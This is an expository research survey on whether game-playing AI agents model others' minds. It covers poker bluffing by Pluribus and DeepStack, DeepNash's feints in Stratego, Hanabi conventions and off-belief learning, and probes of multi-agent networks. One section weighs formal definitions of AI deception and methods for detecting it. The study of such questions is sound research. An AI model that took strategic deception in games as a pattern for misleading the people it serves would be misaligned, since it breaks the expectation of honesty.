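*Learning to Bluff* (2007) describes agents that learned by reinforcement learning to predict their opponents' reactions, and concludes that bluffing is "simply playing the odds". *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compares counterfactual regret minimization with a network that learns the value of each action from reward. Both bluffed in a six-card game, but the network bluffed more cautiously and more successfully. Because the two methods are so different, it is more likely that both bluffed because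 of the game's incentives than because both had a theory of mind.

Beliefs enter the training in one place. To calculate the value of calling with the Queen, the algorithm weights each card player 1 might hold by how often player 1 bets with it. These weights are in the ratio a to 3a, as in player 2's belief. But the algorithm uses them to improve player 2's strategy and does not store them in player 1's table.

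A defender of the belief-modeling view can reply that some programs do keep such information while they play. Pluribus calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand. It then works out a strategy for all those hands together before picking an action for the one it holds. Like the range DeepStack keeps for itself, these probabilities describe how the hand looks to a well-informed observer. After a bet in Kuhn poker, they would be 25% for the Jack and 75% for the King, even if the program held the Jack.

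Pluribus's choices depend on these probabilities, but its designers built them in, as DeepStack's designers did. Pluribus also does not adapt to what a particular opponent has noticed. Its search allows for opponents who play differently later in the hand by letting each player choose among a precomputed strategy and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. These strategies differ in behavior and do not refer to what anyone believes.

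### What observers made of Pluribus and DeepNash

Pluribus, developed by Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI, won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Carnegie Mellon published a video of what it called a "massive bluff", but Facebook AI described bluffing as balancing how often one bets with weak and strong hands. Brown, one of its developers, told Popular Science (*Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*) that Pluribus focuses on being unpredictable, since opponents would fold to a player who bet only good hands.

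Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) used the same video in *AI Deception* as an example of an AI system that had learned to deceive. Pluribus did not have the best cards, but it made a large bet that would normally indicate a strong hand, and the other players folded.

DeepNash's bluffs in Stratego took longer to set up. In one game against a person, it chased a Colonel with an unidentified Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were its Marshal. The opponent led the Scout toward a Spy, which can capture a Marshal by attacking it, and lost the Spy when it attacked. In another game, DeepNash moved its real Marshal in a way that the opponent took for a bluff, and the opponent lost a Colonel attacking it. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" because a human observer might naturally interpret the moves that way.

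DeepNash also treated hidden information as valuable when it wasn't bluffing. In one position, it had lost more valuable pieces than its opponent, but the opponent's best pieces were revealed and none of its own were. Its value estimate corresponded to about a 70% chance of winning, and it won. In another position, it assigned zero probability to capturing a mid-ranked piece with its second-strongest piece, probably because the capture would have revealed the stronger piece.

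These choices are better evidence than bluffing that DeepNash accounts for what its opponent knows. However, DeepNash's input marks which of its own pieces have moved or been revealed. Hidden pieces tend to be more useful in self-play, so the network could have learned to value them more highly without representing what its opponent doesn't know.

### Is an equilibrium bluff deception?

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing another agent to have a false belief. A feint in sport counts as deception under this definition even though nobody says anything false, but misleading somebody by accident does not. Because it is controversial whether AI systems have intentions, Park and colleagues instead define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

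An equilibrium bluff may not meet even this looser definition. A player 2 who knows the strategy believes that 25% of bets come from the Jack, which is correct over many hands, so this player is uncertain but not mistaken. A bet lowers the probability player 2 assigns to the Jack from 50% to 25%, which moves player 2 away from the truth when player 1 holds the Jack and toward it when player 1 holds the King. People who don't know how often Pluribus bluffs could be systematically wrong about its hands, so the definition fits the video better than it fits Kuhn poker between perfect players.

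Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a more formal definition that Ward had developed with other colleagues. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the statement, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the statement.

The definition reduces belief and intention to behavior. T believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. S intends an outcome if it chooses one policy over another because of that outcome, meaning that S would accept the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

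In the example, S is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. A weak S would rather retreat, but it defends its position because T attacks whenever S retreats. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat. A weak S therefore intends to prevent the attack, and all three conditions hold.

Suppose that in Kuhn poker player 1 bets the Jack, player 2 folds the Queen, and the statement is "player 1 holds the King". Player 2 would have folded if it had seen a King and called if it had seen a Jack, so by the formal definition it believes the statement, although a well-informed player 2 gives it a probability of only 75%. Player 1 does not believe the statement because it can see its own Jack. The second and third conditions therefore hold.

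The first condition is harder to apply. In equilibrium, bluffing earns no more than checking the Jack, so the chance of a fold gives player 1 no reason to prefer the bluff. If player 2 called with the Queen only a fifth of the time, a bluff would lose an average of 0.8 chips instead of 1, and the folds alone would make it better than checking. The same table, with the same probability of betting the Jack, could therefore count as deceptive against one opponent but not another. Sahbane and colleagues also define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. The learning algorithm would meet this definition, but a finished table would not.

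Later papers disagree about what else deception needs:

- *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) keeps the three conditions and considers it an advantage that nobody has to examine a system's internal representations to apply them.
- A 2025 survey with the same title as Park and colleagues' paper, *AI Deception* (2025), counts bluffs by poker programs as deception.
- *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires the deceiver to privately maintain an accurate representation of the truth. The Kuhn player passes easily, because its own card determines which row of the table it uses.
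- *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) separates strategic from reflexive deception according to what the deceiver believes.

Of these definitions, the standard philosophical one comes closest to requiring a model of the opponent's beliefs, since it is hard to intend an opponent to hold a false belief without representing that belief. An agent whose bluff is deceptive under one of the other definitions may or may not have such a model.

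### Tests that could tell

Bets alone don't show whether an agent models its opponent's beliefs. *Poker Arena* (2026), which tests language models, notes that a log of actions can't distinguish a deliberate bluff from an accidental bet with a weak hand, so it has another language model judge the player's written reasoning. This method doesn't work for agents trained without text, which don't write down their reasons. *Readable Minds* (2026) separates bluffs that language models make regardless of the opponent from those they make because they predict a fold, but an agent can predict a fold without modeling its opponent's beliefs.

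A more informative test would change only what the opponent has seen. In each case below, player 1 holds the Jack, and player 2 acts sensibly on what it has seen.

| What player 2 has seen of player 1's hand | Result of betting | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 on average | −1 |
| The Jack | −2 | −1 |
| A King, which somebody then secretly swapped for the Jack | +1 | −1 |

An agent that attributes beliefs should never bluff in the second case and always bluff in the third, which tests whether it can attribute a false belief. An agent that only counts how often player 2 has called would act the same way in all three. The agent must not have trained on these cases, or it could simply learn not to bet when its card has been shown.

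Another test would compare an agent's play against two opponents with identical records of calling and folding, one that learns from what it sees and one that follows a fixed rule. Both would see the agent caught in a bluff. An agent that models what its opponents learn should then become more careful against the first but not the second. Showing that an agent stops bluffing an opponent who always calls would not be enough, since it could do that by keeping a tally of calls.

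People seem to notice whether an opponent learns. Ogawa and Kameda (2019), in *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction*, had people play an economic game against a human, a program that learned and a program with fixed probabilities. Participants played similarly against the first two and very differently against the third.

Researchers have tested parts of this on agents trained without text. The experiment in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to the test in which the opponent can see the card. An agent was trained in a grid world modeled on the chimpanzee food experiments. It earned 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent couldn't see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could see. The agent learned to pass simple versions of the task,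 which required it to combine the food's position with the dominant's position and orientation. But Povinelli and Vonk's objection applies in full, because the reward depended directly on the dominant's line of sight and the agent could have learned a geometric rule.

Murgoci and colleagues' experiments with the poker agent AlphaExploitem come closer to the test with opponents that can't draw inferences. They gave the agent a memory of earlier hands against the same opponent and trained it partly against simple programs that never learn. One of these programs, the "calling station", calls every bet when it holds the Queen or the King, so bluffing it with the Jack always loses 2 chips. In Kuhn poker, AlphaExploitem won 0.38 big blinds per hand against the simple programs it had trained with, but only 0.09 when they hid the earlier hands from it. Against unfamiliar programs, it won 0.10 with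 the earlier hands and 0.03 without them.

AlphaExploitem clearly adapts to its opponents, but its winnings don't show whether it stopped bluffing the calling station, and a record of each opponent's habits would be enough to explain the gains. It is still a promising agent to study because it also trained against past copies of itself that remember earlier hands, so it could benefit from tracking what they have seen it do. Researchers could give it two histories in which the opponent has called equally often but has seen the agent's bluffs in only one. If a probe on the agent's memory can tell the two apart, they could then swap that information between the histories and measure whether the agent bluffs more or less often.

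## What do Hanabi agents learn about their partners?

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, partners share one score and gain by telling each other about their cards, but the rules limit what they can say. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, suggests that theory of mind is central to how people first learn to play.

The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees their partner's hand but not their own. They build a pile in each color, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they add, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in their partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which the team can win back by discarding. The team loses a life when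 a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and losing three lives ends the game, usually with a score of zero.

### More than a literal hint

Suppose a player learns from a hint that one of her cards is green. If she and her partner name a color only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this card". This second meaning is a convention, because it comes from the partners' habits rather than the rules.

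Conventions save hint tokens, but they are often arbitrary. One team might name colors to mean "play this" and numbers to mean "keep this", while another does the reverse, and both can do very well. If a player from the first team plays with one from the second, a hint to keep a card makes the partner play it, and they lose a life.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a public belief similar to ReBeL's in poker, with probabilities for each hand based only on what both players have observed. Each turn has three steps:

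1. A policy that receives only public information produces a plan, m, with one action for each hand that the acting player might see in front of its partner.
2. The acting player looks at its partner's actual hand, h, and takes the action m(h).
3. Both players know the plan, so they rule out every hand for which it gives a different action.

After action a, the belief B(h) becomes

- B′(h) = B(h) / sum of B(h′) over all hands h′ with m(h′) = a, if m(h) = a
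- B′(h) = 0 otherwise

Suppose the public belief gives the partner's newest card a 30% chance of being playable, and the plan is to hint red if the card is playable and to discard otherwise. A red hint then raises the chance to 100%, whatever the card's color. The trained agent used a convention much like this. After it hinted red or yellow, the partner's next move was to play its newest card in over 80% of cases. Conventions supplied roughly 40% of the information the players had about their hands.

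The agent averaged 23.92 points in self-play. There are too many possible pairs of hands (about 6 × 10¹³) for an exact update, so the agent keeps separate probabilities for each card and estimates the update from samples.

The public belief also represents what the partner doesn't know. Before the hint, the acting player can see that the partner's newest card is playable, but the probability in the public belief is still only 30%. That is close to the estimate the partner could work out, although the partner also sees the acting player's cards. As in DeepStack and ReBeL, however, designers supplied this representation, and the update is correct only if the partner follows the plan.

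### The Simplified Action Decoder

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) relies on a recurrent network to interpret actions, which can learn to extract the same information from the history of the game. But agents in training sometimes act at random to discover better actions, which makes their actions less informative. If the partner in the example acted at random half the time, choosing evenly among the game's 20 types of action, a red hint would raise the chance of a playable card only to 90%.

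During training, Hu and Foerster therefore also showed each agent the action its partner ranked highest, even when the partner took a random action instead. After training, the partner always takes its highest-ranked action, so the agent doesn't need the extra information.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 Hanabi agents separately, using four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard the partner's first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

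Each agent had learned to interpret hints from one partner, a copy of itself. That partner always used the agent's own convention, so training didn't require the agent to represent the convention as something that could vary. The agent therefore fails the transfer test. This failure doesn't rule out that it represents its usual partner's beliefs, just as a person who speaks only Finnish may understand other people's minds well and still be unable to follow a conversation in Turkish. The gap between self-play and cross-play shows that the partner model is specific to one partner, but not whether it includes that partner's beliefs or only its responses.

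### Other-play

Nothing in the rules of Hanabi distinguishes red from blue, so training runs can easily settle on different colors for the same message. Other-play prevents this by shuffling the color names separately for each player in every training game. It looks for the policy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is one of the 120 ways to rename the colors. If an agent uses a red hint to mean "play your newest card", its partner may see the hint as any of the five colors, so the convention stops working.

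Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, but agents from different runs rarely pick the same one. Other-play agents all choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

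In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to predict whether their own cards were playable instead raised it to 17.65, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. Some private codes remained. For example, one agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are shuffled.

Other-play agents also tend to name a playable card's number to mean "play", according to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). Researchers made a contrasting agent by giving it extra reward for color hints early in training, and other-play agents averaged only 4.05 points with it.

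Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, including points from games in which the team ran out of lives. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents whose training differed only in the random seed. High cross-play scores between such similar agents can therefore be a poor guide to how well they play with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem by varying implementation details as well as the seed.

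### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how an agent interprets the past. The agent assumes that a fixed policy, π₀, chose all past actions, but that the policy it is learning, π₁, will choose all future ones. Let x be everything the player has observed and s a full situation, including the hidden cards. The value of an action a and the probability of choosing it are

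Q(a | x) = sum over s of P(s | x, π₀) × V(s, a)

π₁(a | x) = exp(Q(a | x)/T) / sum over b of exp(Q(b | x)/T)

V(s, a) is the expected score from taking action a in situation s if everyone then follows π₁. A small T makes the agent choose the best action almost every time.

At the first level, π₀ acts at random. A green hint from a random partner shows only that the card is green, so the agent can't learn to read anything more into it. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because its future partner will act sensibly on the literal information. Hu and colleagues proved that each choice of π₀ and T leads to only one π₁, so separate training runs should produce the same policy.

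Off-belief learning was first tested in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play agents used the light, but in about half the runs they learned that "on" meant the cat and in the other half the dog, so agents paired across runs were as likely to lose 10 points as to win them. With off-belief learning, Alice removed the barrier and the team earned 5 points in every pairing.

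The second level interprets hints as if a first-level agent had given them. First-level agents tend to point out useful cards, so a hint that a card is green is evidence that the card is worth playing. Each later level interprets hints as if the level below it had given them. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, including games played with a network that imitates people.

| Method | With a copy | In cross-play | With the imitation network |
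|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1's performance shows how well a team can play with almost no conventions. It had full information about the color and number of more than 60% of the cards it played. Level 4 played as well with a copy of itself as the other methods did, and almost as well in cross-play.

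### Networks that predict hands, and an agent that estimates its partner's beliefs

*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trained a separate network to predict an agent's own hand, one card at a time, from the history of the game. The network predicted cards much better than hints and card counting alone could, so it had learned to extract information from the partner's choices. Using the network to search for better actions raised the average score from 24.08 to 24.48. Ataraxos predicts hidden Stratego pieces in a similar way, and Sokota and colleagues also trained a belief network for Hanabi.

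That figure is for games in which only one of the two players searched. When both searched, the average fell to 24.34. Each player's belief network still modeled the partner as following the original policy, so its predictions became less reliable when the partner used search to improve on that policy.

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2019) gave their agents an estimate of what the partner believes about its own hand, in addition to an estimate of the agent's own hand. The agent first works out its own most likely hand and treats those as the cards the partner can see. It then returns the partner's cards to the pool of unknown cards and calculates how likely each card is from the partner's point of view. The agent earns extra reward for actions that bring this estimated belief closer to the partner's real hand.

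Giving agents the estimate without the extra reward did not improve on the baseline. In the main comparison, agents with the estimate averaged 21.43 points in two-player self-play, compared with 20.64 for the baseline and 21.55 for agents that estimated only their own hands. Estimating others' beliefs helped more with four players, where agents scored 19.13 points compared with 17.40. The calculation uses only the literal content of hints, so it would miss anything a partner had inferred from a convention.

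### Playing with people

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced stand-ins for human players. These are networks that were trained to imitate the play in over 100,000 two-player games from a Hanabi website, then improved by reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. The stand-ins average about 22.8 points when they play with one another. The table shows how other agents performed when paired with them on the challenge's first leaderboard.

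| Agent | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Agent trained with a network that imitates people | 19.41 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, given a description of human conventions | 9.91 |
| Network that only imitates people | 2.12 |

The best agent never trained on human games, while the second- and last-placed agents depended on a public set of 1,858 games. The challenge also tests how well agents predict people's moves. The network that only imitates people was the best predictor among the agents in the table tested this way, but it was the worst partner. The agent trained with such a network was among the worst predictors, probably because a good partner for people doesn't have to play as they do. Predicting what a person would do is therefore neither enough for good cooperation nor clearly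 necessary, at least when the predictions come from the agent's own policy. Dizdarević and colleagues have yet to confirm the results with real people.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much players rely on more than literal hints. It compares how often played cards should fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, with how often they did fail.

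| Players | Expected failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% |

People and higher-level agents play many cards that would be risky if hints were taken only literally, and these plays usually succeed. In older games between people and programs, people's plays failed 34.4% of the time with a program that chose hints without considering intentions. They failed 14.4% and 17.6% of the time with two programs that chose hints to get the person to take a particular action, although the plays were about equally risky on a literal reading of the hints.

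An agent can play worse when it ignores its partner's habits. When a level 1 agent played with a level 5 partner, the cards it played that no hint had pointed to failed 19.5 percentage points more often than expected. This is probably because the partner would have hinted at a playable card, so the lack of a hint suggested that the card was not playable, but the level 1 agent had learned to ignore missing hints.

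### What the partner knows, or a private code?

A private code best explains the collapse of the Simplified Action Decoder in cross-play. An agent can use such a code without representing beliefs. To choose a red hint, it needs to predict only that its partner will respond by playing its newest card. Similarly, a bluffer in Kuhn poker needs to predict only how often the opponent calls. Interpreting a code can be just as simple. Fukushima and colleagues tested a program that always plays the card its partner has pointed to. When the partner pointed out playable cards, the program's plays failed up to 15.5 percentage points less often than expected from the literal evidence.

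Off-belief learning provides the best evidence for the other reading, because its agents cooperate well with partners whose conventions they have never encountered. Telling a partner something it doesn't know is useful whatever its conventions are. It also makes sense for Alice to give up reward to remove the barrier only because Bob can't see the animal. But Bob could never see it during training, so Alice may have learned only that removing the barrier leads to a correct guess. A stricter test would let Bob see the animal beforehand in some games and check whether Alice, without further training, leaves the barrier in place in those games.

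A partner's knowledge varies in Hanabi, and a good agent has to avoid wasting hint tokens on what the partner already knows. It could do this without representing the partner's ignorance, because every hint is public and appears in the agent's input. For example, the rule "point out a playable card that no hint has pointed to" would work. The agents of Foerster and Fuchs do track what the partner doesn't know, but only because their designers built in the calculation.

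Studies of these agents rely mainly on scores and patterns of play rather than probes of their hidden layers. Agents with opposite conventions would be good subjects for probing. After the same color hint, an agent should represent its partner as expecting the card to be playable if its convention is that colors mean "play", but not if they mean "keep". A probe of the hidden layers would have to predict this expectation better than a probe given only the record of hints, and changing the representation it reads should change whether the agent repeats the message.

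Mismatched conventions can also give a partner false beliefs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case with two language models in a small version of the game. GPT 5.2 held a playable red 1 and a useless yellow 1 that an earlier hint had marked as a 1. Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1", expecting its partner to play the newly marked red card. GPT 5.2 assumed that hints point only to playable cards, so it played the yellow card and lost the team's only life. Two copies of a self-play agent interpret each hint the same way, so they get little practice during training at noticing that a partner has misunderstood.

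## Can other agents' goals be read from a trained agent's hidden layers?

Hanabi players all share the goal of a high score, but agents moving around a simulated space may each have a different destination. Researchers can therefore test whether one agent's destination can be read from another agent's hidden layers.

The method comes from studies of a single agent's plans, such as the Sokoban experiments of Bush and colleagues. They probed the network, intervened on it, and tracked how its plans formed. When they made the agent stand still for its first five turns, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved, which suggests that the network kept refining its plan. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from such pauses only once the probes could read its plans well. Studies of what agents represent about other agents have mostly used only probes, although a few recent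 ones also include interventions.

### Three agents and three landmarks

At the University of Tartu, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. At every time step, the agents' reward is

r = −(sum over landmarks of the distance to the nearest agent) − (number of collisions)

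Nobody tells the agents who should go where, so they have to spread out by themselves.

Each agent has its own network with two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. The 14 inputs are the agent's own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to it. After 100,000 training episodes, the team recorded 4,000 more, each 25 steps long. They then trained a separate linear probe for each time step to predict, from one agent's activations, which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode.

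Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. In an extended version of the study, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), probes on the first hidden layer were right 55% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% to 70% in 2018. Their accuracy rose as the episode went on. Probes on the raw input and on the network's output did little better than chance. Probes on the second hidden layer did worse than those on the first, perhaps because the second layer relates more to the agent's own next action.

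The same kind of probe recovers much more information from the first layer than from the input, so the first layer passes the input test. The team concluded that the agents learn to model one another's intentions, and used "intentions" to mean plans to cover a particular landmark.

### Favorite landmarks

The team had to change the training before these probes could give meaningful results, because with the standard training method each agent developed a favorite landmark. The table shows how often each agent covered each landmark in one training run, counting only the 48% of episodes that ended with exactly one agent at every landmark.

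| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered landmark 1 | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Covered landmark 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Covered landmark 3 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

In those episodes, a probe could predict agent 3's destination with 99% accuracy by always outputting "landmark 3", regardless of its input activations. That accuracy would come from agent 3's habit of going to landmark 3, so it would not show what the other agents represent.

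The favorites are similar to a private convention in Hanabi. Each agent's input always listed the other agents in the same order, so an agent could learn fixed assumptions about each of them. Shuffling the order in every episode removed most of this regularity, and the accuracies of 55% to 80% come from agents trained that way.

To test how much the original agents relied on their favorite landmarks, the team placed each agent with two "Sheldon" agents. Each Sheldon goes straight to a fixed landmark, which leaves one landmark for the trained agent. The next table shows how often the three agents covered all the landmarks, depending on which one was left free.

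| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only landmark 1 free | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Only landmark 2 free | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Only landmark 3 free | 3% | 2% | 78% |

Agents playing with their usual partners succeeded in 48% of episodes. An agent left with its favorite landmark did better, because the Sheldons always occupied the other two. An agent left with its least favorite landmark almost always failed, even though it could see the Sheldons on the others. It didn't use whatever it represented about them to choose the free landmark.

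The team then compared four ways of training, averaging over five runs of each.

| Training method | Success with usual partners | Success with Sheldons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Several versions of each agent, for variety | 60.8% | 29.5% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| One network shared by all three agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |

Training several versions of each agent did not help with the Sheldons because the agents still developed favorites. Agents trained with shuffling did about equally well with both kinds of partner, so their behavior passes a modest transfer test. The team did not report whether the probes stayed accurate with the Sheldons, which would have tested whether the representation also transfers.

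### Position, destination or goal?

The near-chance result for the raw input is less impressive than it looks. The input contains everything needed to work out which landmark is nearest to a partner, but a linear probe can't do the calculation. On a line, a partner at x is nearer to a landmark at a than to one at b if

(b − a)(2x − a − b) < 0

The rule multiplies positions, while a linear probe can only add them with fixed weights. If landmark 1 is on the left and landmark 2 on the right, moving right brings the partner closer to landmark 2, but if the landmarks are swapped, the same movement brings it closer to landmark 1. No single weight for the partner's position works in both cases. A hidden layer can make such combinations readable to a linear probe, and even an untrained layer might do so to some extent. The chess studies checked for this by probing networks with random weights, but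 the Tartu team did not report such a check.

Chance is also too low a baseline. If the three agents end up at different landmarks, a probe that can read only the agent's own destination can rule out that landmark for each partner and guess between the other two. It will be right 50% of the time. The early accuracy of 55% is barely above this, so much of it could come from the agent's own plan. The later accuracy of 80% requires some information about the partners.

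The agents may not need much information about their partners' goals. According to the 2022 version of the study, an agent has to work out only whether its intended landmark will be available, not which partner will go to which of the others. This could explain why accuracy stays below 100% even in the last steps, when a partner's position usually shows which landmark it has chosen.

One more case distinguishes between the possibilities. An agent is heading for landmark 2 while its partner is passing landmark 1 on the way to landmark 3. Then somebody swaps landmarks 1 and 3 in full view.

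| What the agent represents about its partner | Forecast before the swap | Forecast just after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest landmark | Landmark 1 | Landmark 3 |
| The destination its motion points to | Landmark 3 | Landmark 1 |
| The landmark it wants | Landmark 3 | Landmark 3 |
| Only whether it will take landmark 2 | It won't | It won't |

The Tartu agents can't represent the second or third of these for an unfamiliar partner. Their input doesn't include the partners' velocities and they have no memory, so each forecast depends on a single snapshot of positions. Two partners with different goals look identical to an agent if they are in the same place. The information the probe read is therefore best described as a rough guess at a partner's destination based on its position, not as goal attribution. Such a guess is useful for spreading out over three landmarks.

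### Capture the Flag, Dota 2 and hide-and-seek

Agents with memory in richer games could represent more. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flags on maps that change every game. The agents learned from screen pixels and the game's points, playing with and against one another. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two strong human players.

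The researchers wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", and found that linear probes could predict the answers to many of them from an agent's internal state. For example, a probe for whether both flags were away from their bases scored 91% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by ordinary self-play. Knowledge about the agent's own base appeared first in training, and knowledge about the flags appeared before knowledge about a teammate's situation.

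After about 45,000 games, information about whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron carried it, active if and only if the teammate had the flag. A player holding the enemy flag has a strong reason to run home with it, so the neuron would also help predict where the teammate is going. But like the red scarf in the cup game, it would do so as a cue that goes along with a goal. To find out whether the network represents the goal itself, researchers would need flag carriers with different goals, such as one that runs home and another that lures opponents away from a teammate.

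The probes for OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team game Dota 2, mainly show how to read an agent's own plans. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes small networks attached to the agent's memory to predict later events, including whether the character it controlled would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. Training most of these networks did not alter the agent, so they worked as probes, though the one that predicted the chance of winning had a slight influence. A forecast of the agent's own attack is little evidence of what it thinks the defenders are trying to do.

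Probes for the defenders' plans would face a further difficulty. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes training games against current or past versions of the same model. A probe could therefore predict the defenders' plans accurately by detecting what OpenAI Five would do in their place.

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek study (Baker et al., 2019), hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Losing many games in which the ramp was left unlocked would teach hiders to lock it, even if they did not represent what the seekers wanted it for. The researchers also tested the agents on separate memory, counting and building tasks to see what carried over from hide-and-seek, but these tasks did not measure what a hider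 represented about a seeker's goals.

### A private goal in a three-corridor world

A better test gives each agent a goal that the other can't see. Cao's 2026 blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small, informal experiment of this kind. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid, and each is assigned to reach the end of the left, center or right corridor. They lose points if they collide by entering a narrow passage at the same time. Agent A sees its own assignment but can learn agent B's only by watching B move. Both agents use a network with memory, modified from the one in the Sokoban study.

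Cao trained linear probes to read B's corridor from A's activations. The probes were scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three corridors and averages the results. The score was 0.344 before any agent had moved, which is about chance, and 0.903 by the fifth step. The low starting score means the probes weren't relying on A's own assignment, as they could have in the landmark task.

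But the high score may only reflect B's current position, since the grid is so small that after five steps B may already be in its corridor or just below it. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes on the raw board. Cao did not report this comparison, which would show whether A's network had inferred anything beyond B's position. A stricter test would score the probes only when B's position still fits at least two corridors.

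Cao then added the probe's weights for a corridor to A's activations during a game, to make A's network represent B as heading there. A's move probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its later behavior hardly changed. Only the weights for the right corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random change, 1.35 times as large. Cao's explanation is that A's policy may not rely on the activations from which a probe can best read B's corridor.

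The task may also explain this result. A has to reach its assigned corridor whatever B does, so a changed forecast of B's corridor should affect when A enters a passage more than where it goes. A also keeps seeing B, and each new observation could correct the false information. In the Sokoban experiments, by contrast, the team repeated part of the change at every step, and the forecasts they changed were about the agent's own route. For a fairer test, researchers could hide B behind a wall after its first few steps and let A choose between two corridors. Changing A's network to represent B as heading left should then make A go right.

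### Why shared weights confuse the result

Cao's two agents are copies of one network, which he considers a serious flaw. The shared weights can't by themselves reveal B's assignment, because they are the same whichever corridor B receives. The probe's chance-level score at the start supports this. But sharing weights makes a successful probe harder to interpret in two ways.

First, two copies that see nearly the same board may have similar activations. B's network must represent B's route to follow it. As B moves toward the left corridor, the features that represent "a route through the left corridor" may become active in both copies. A probe could then decode B's plan from A's activations, even if A's network doesn't connect that route with B in particular.

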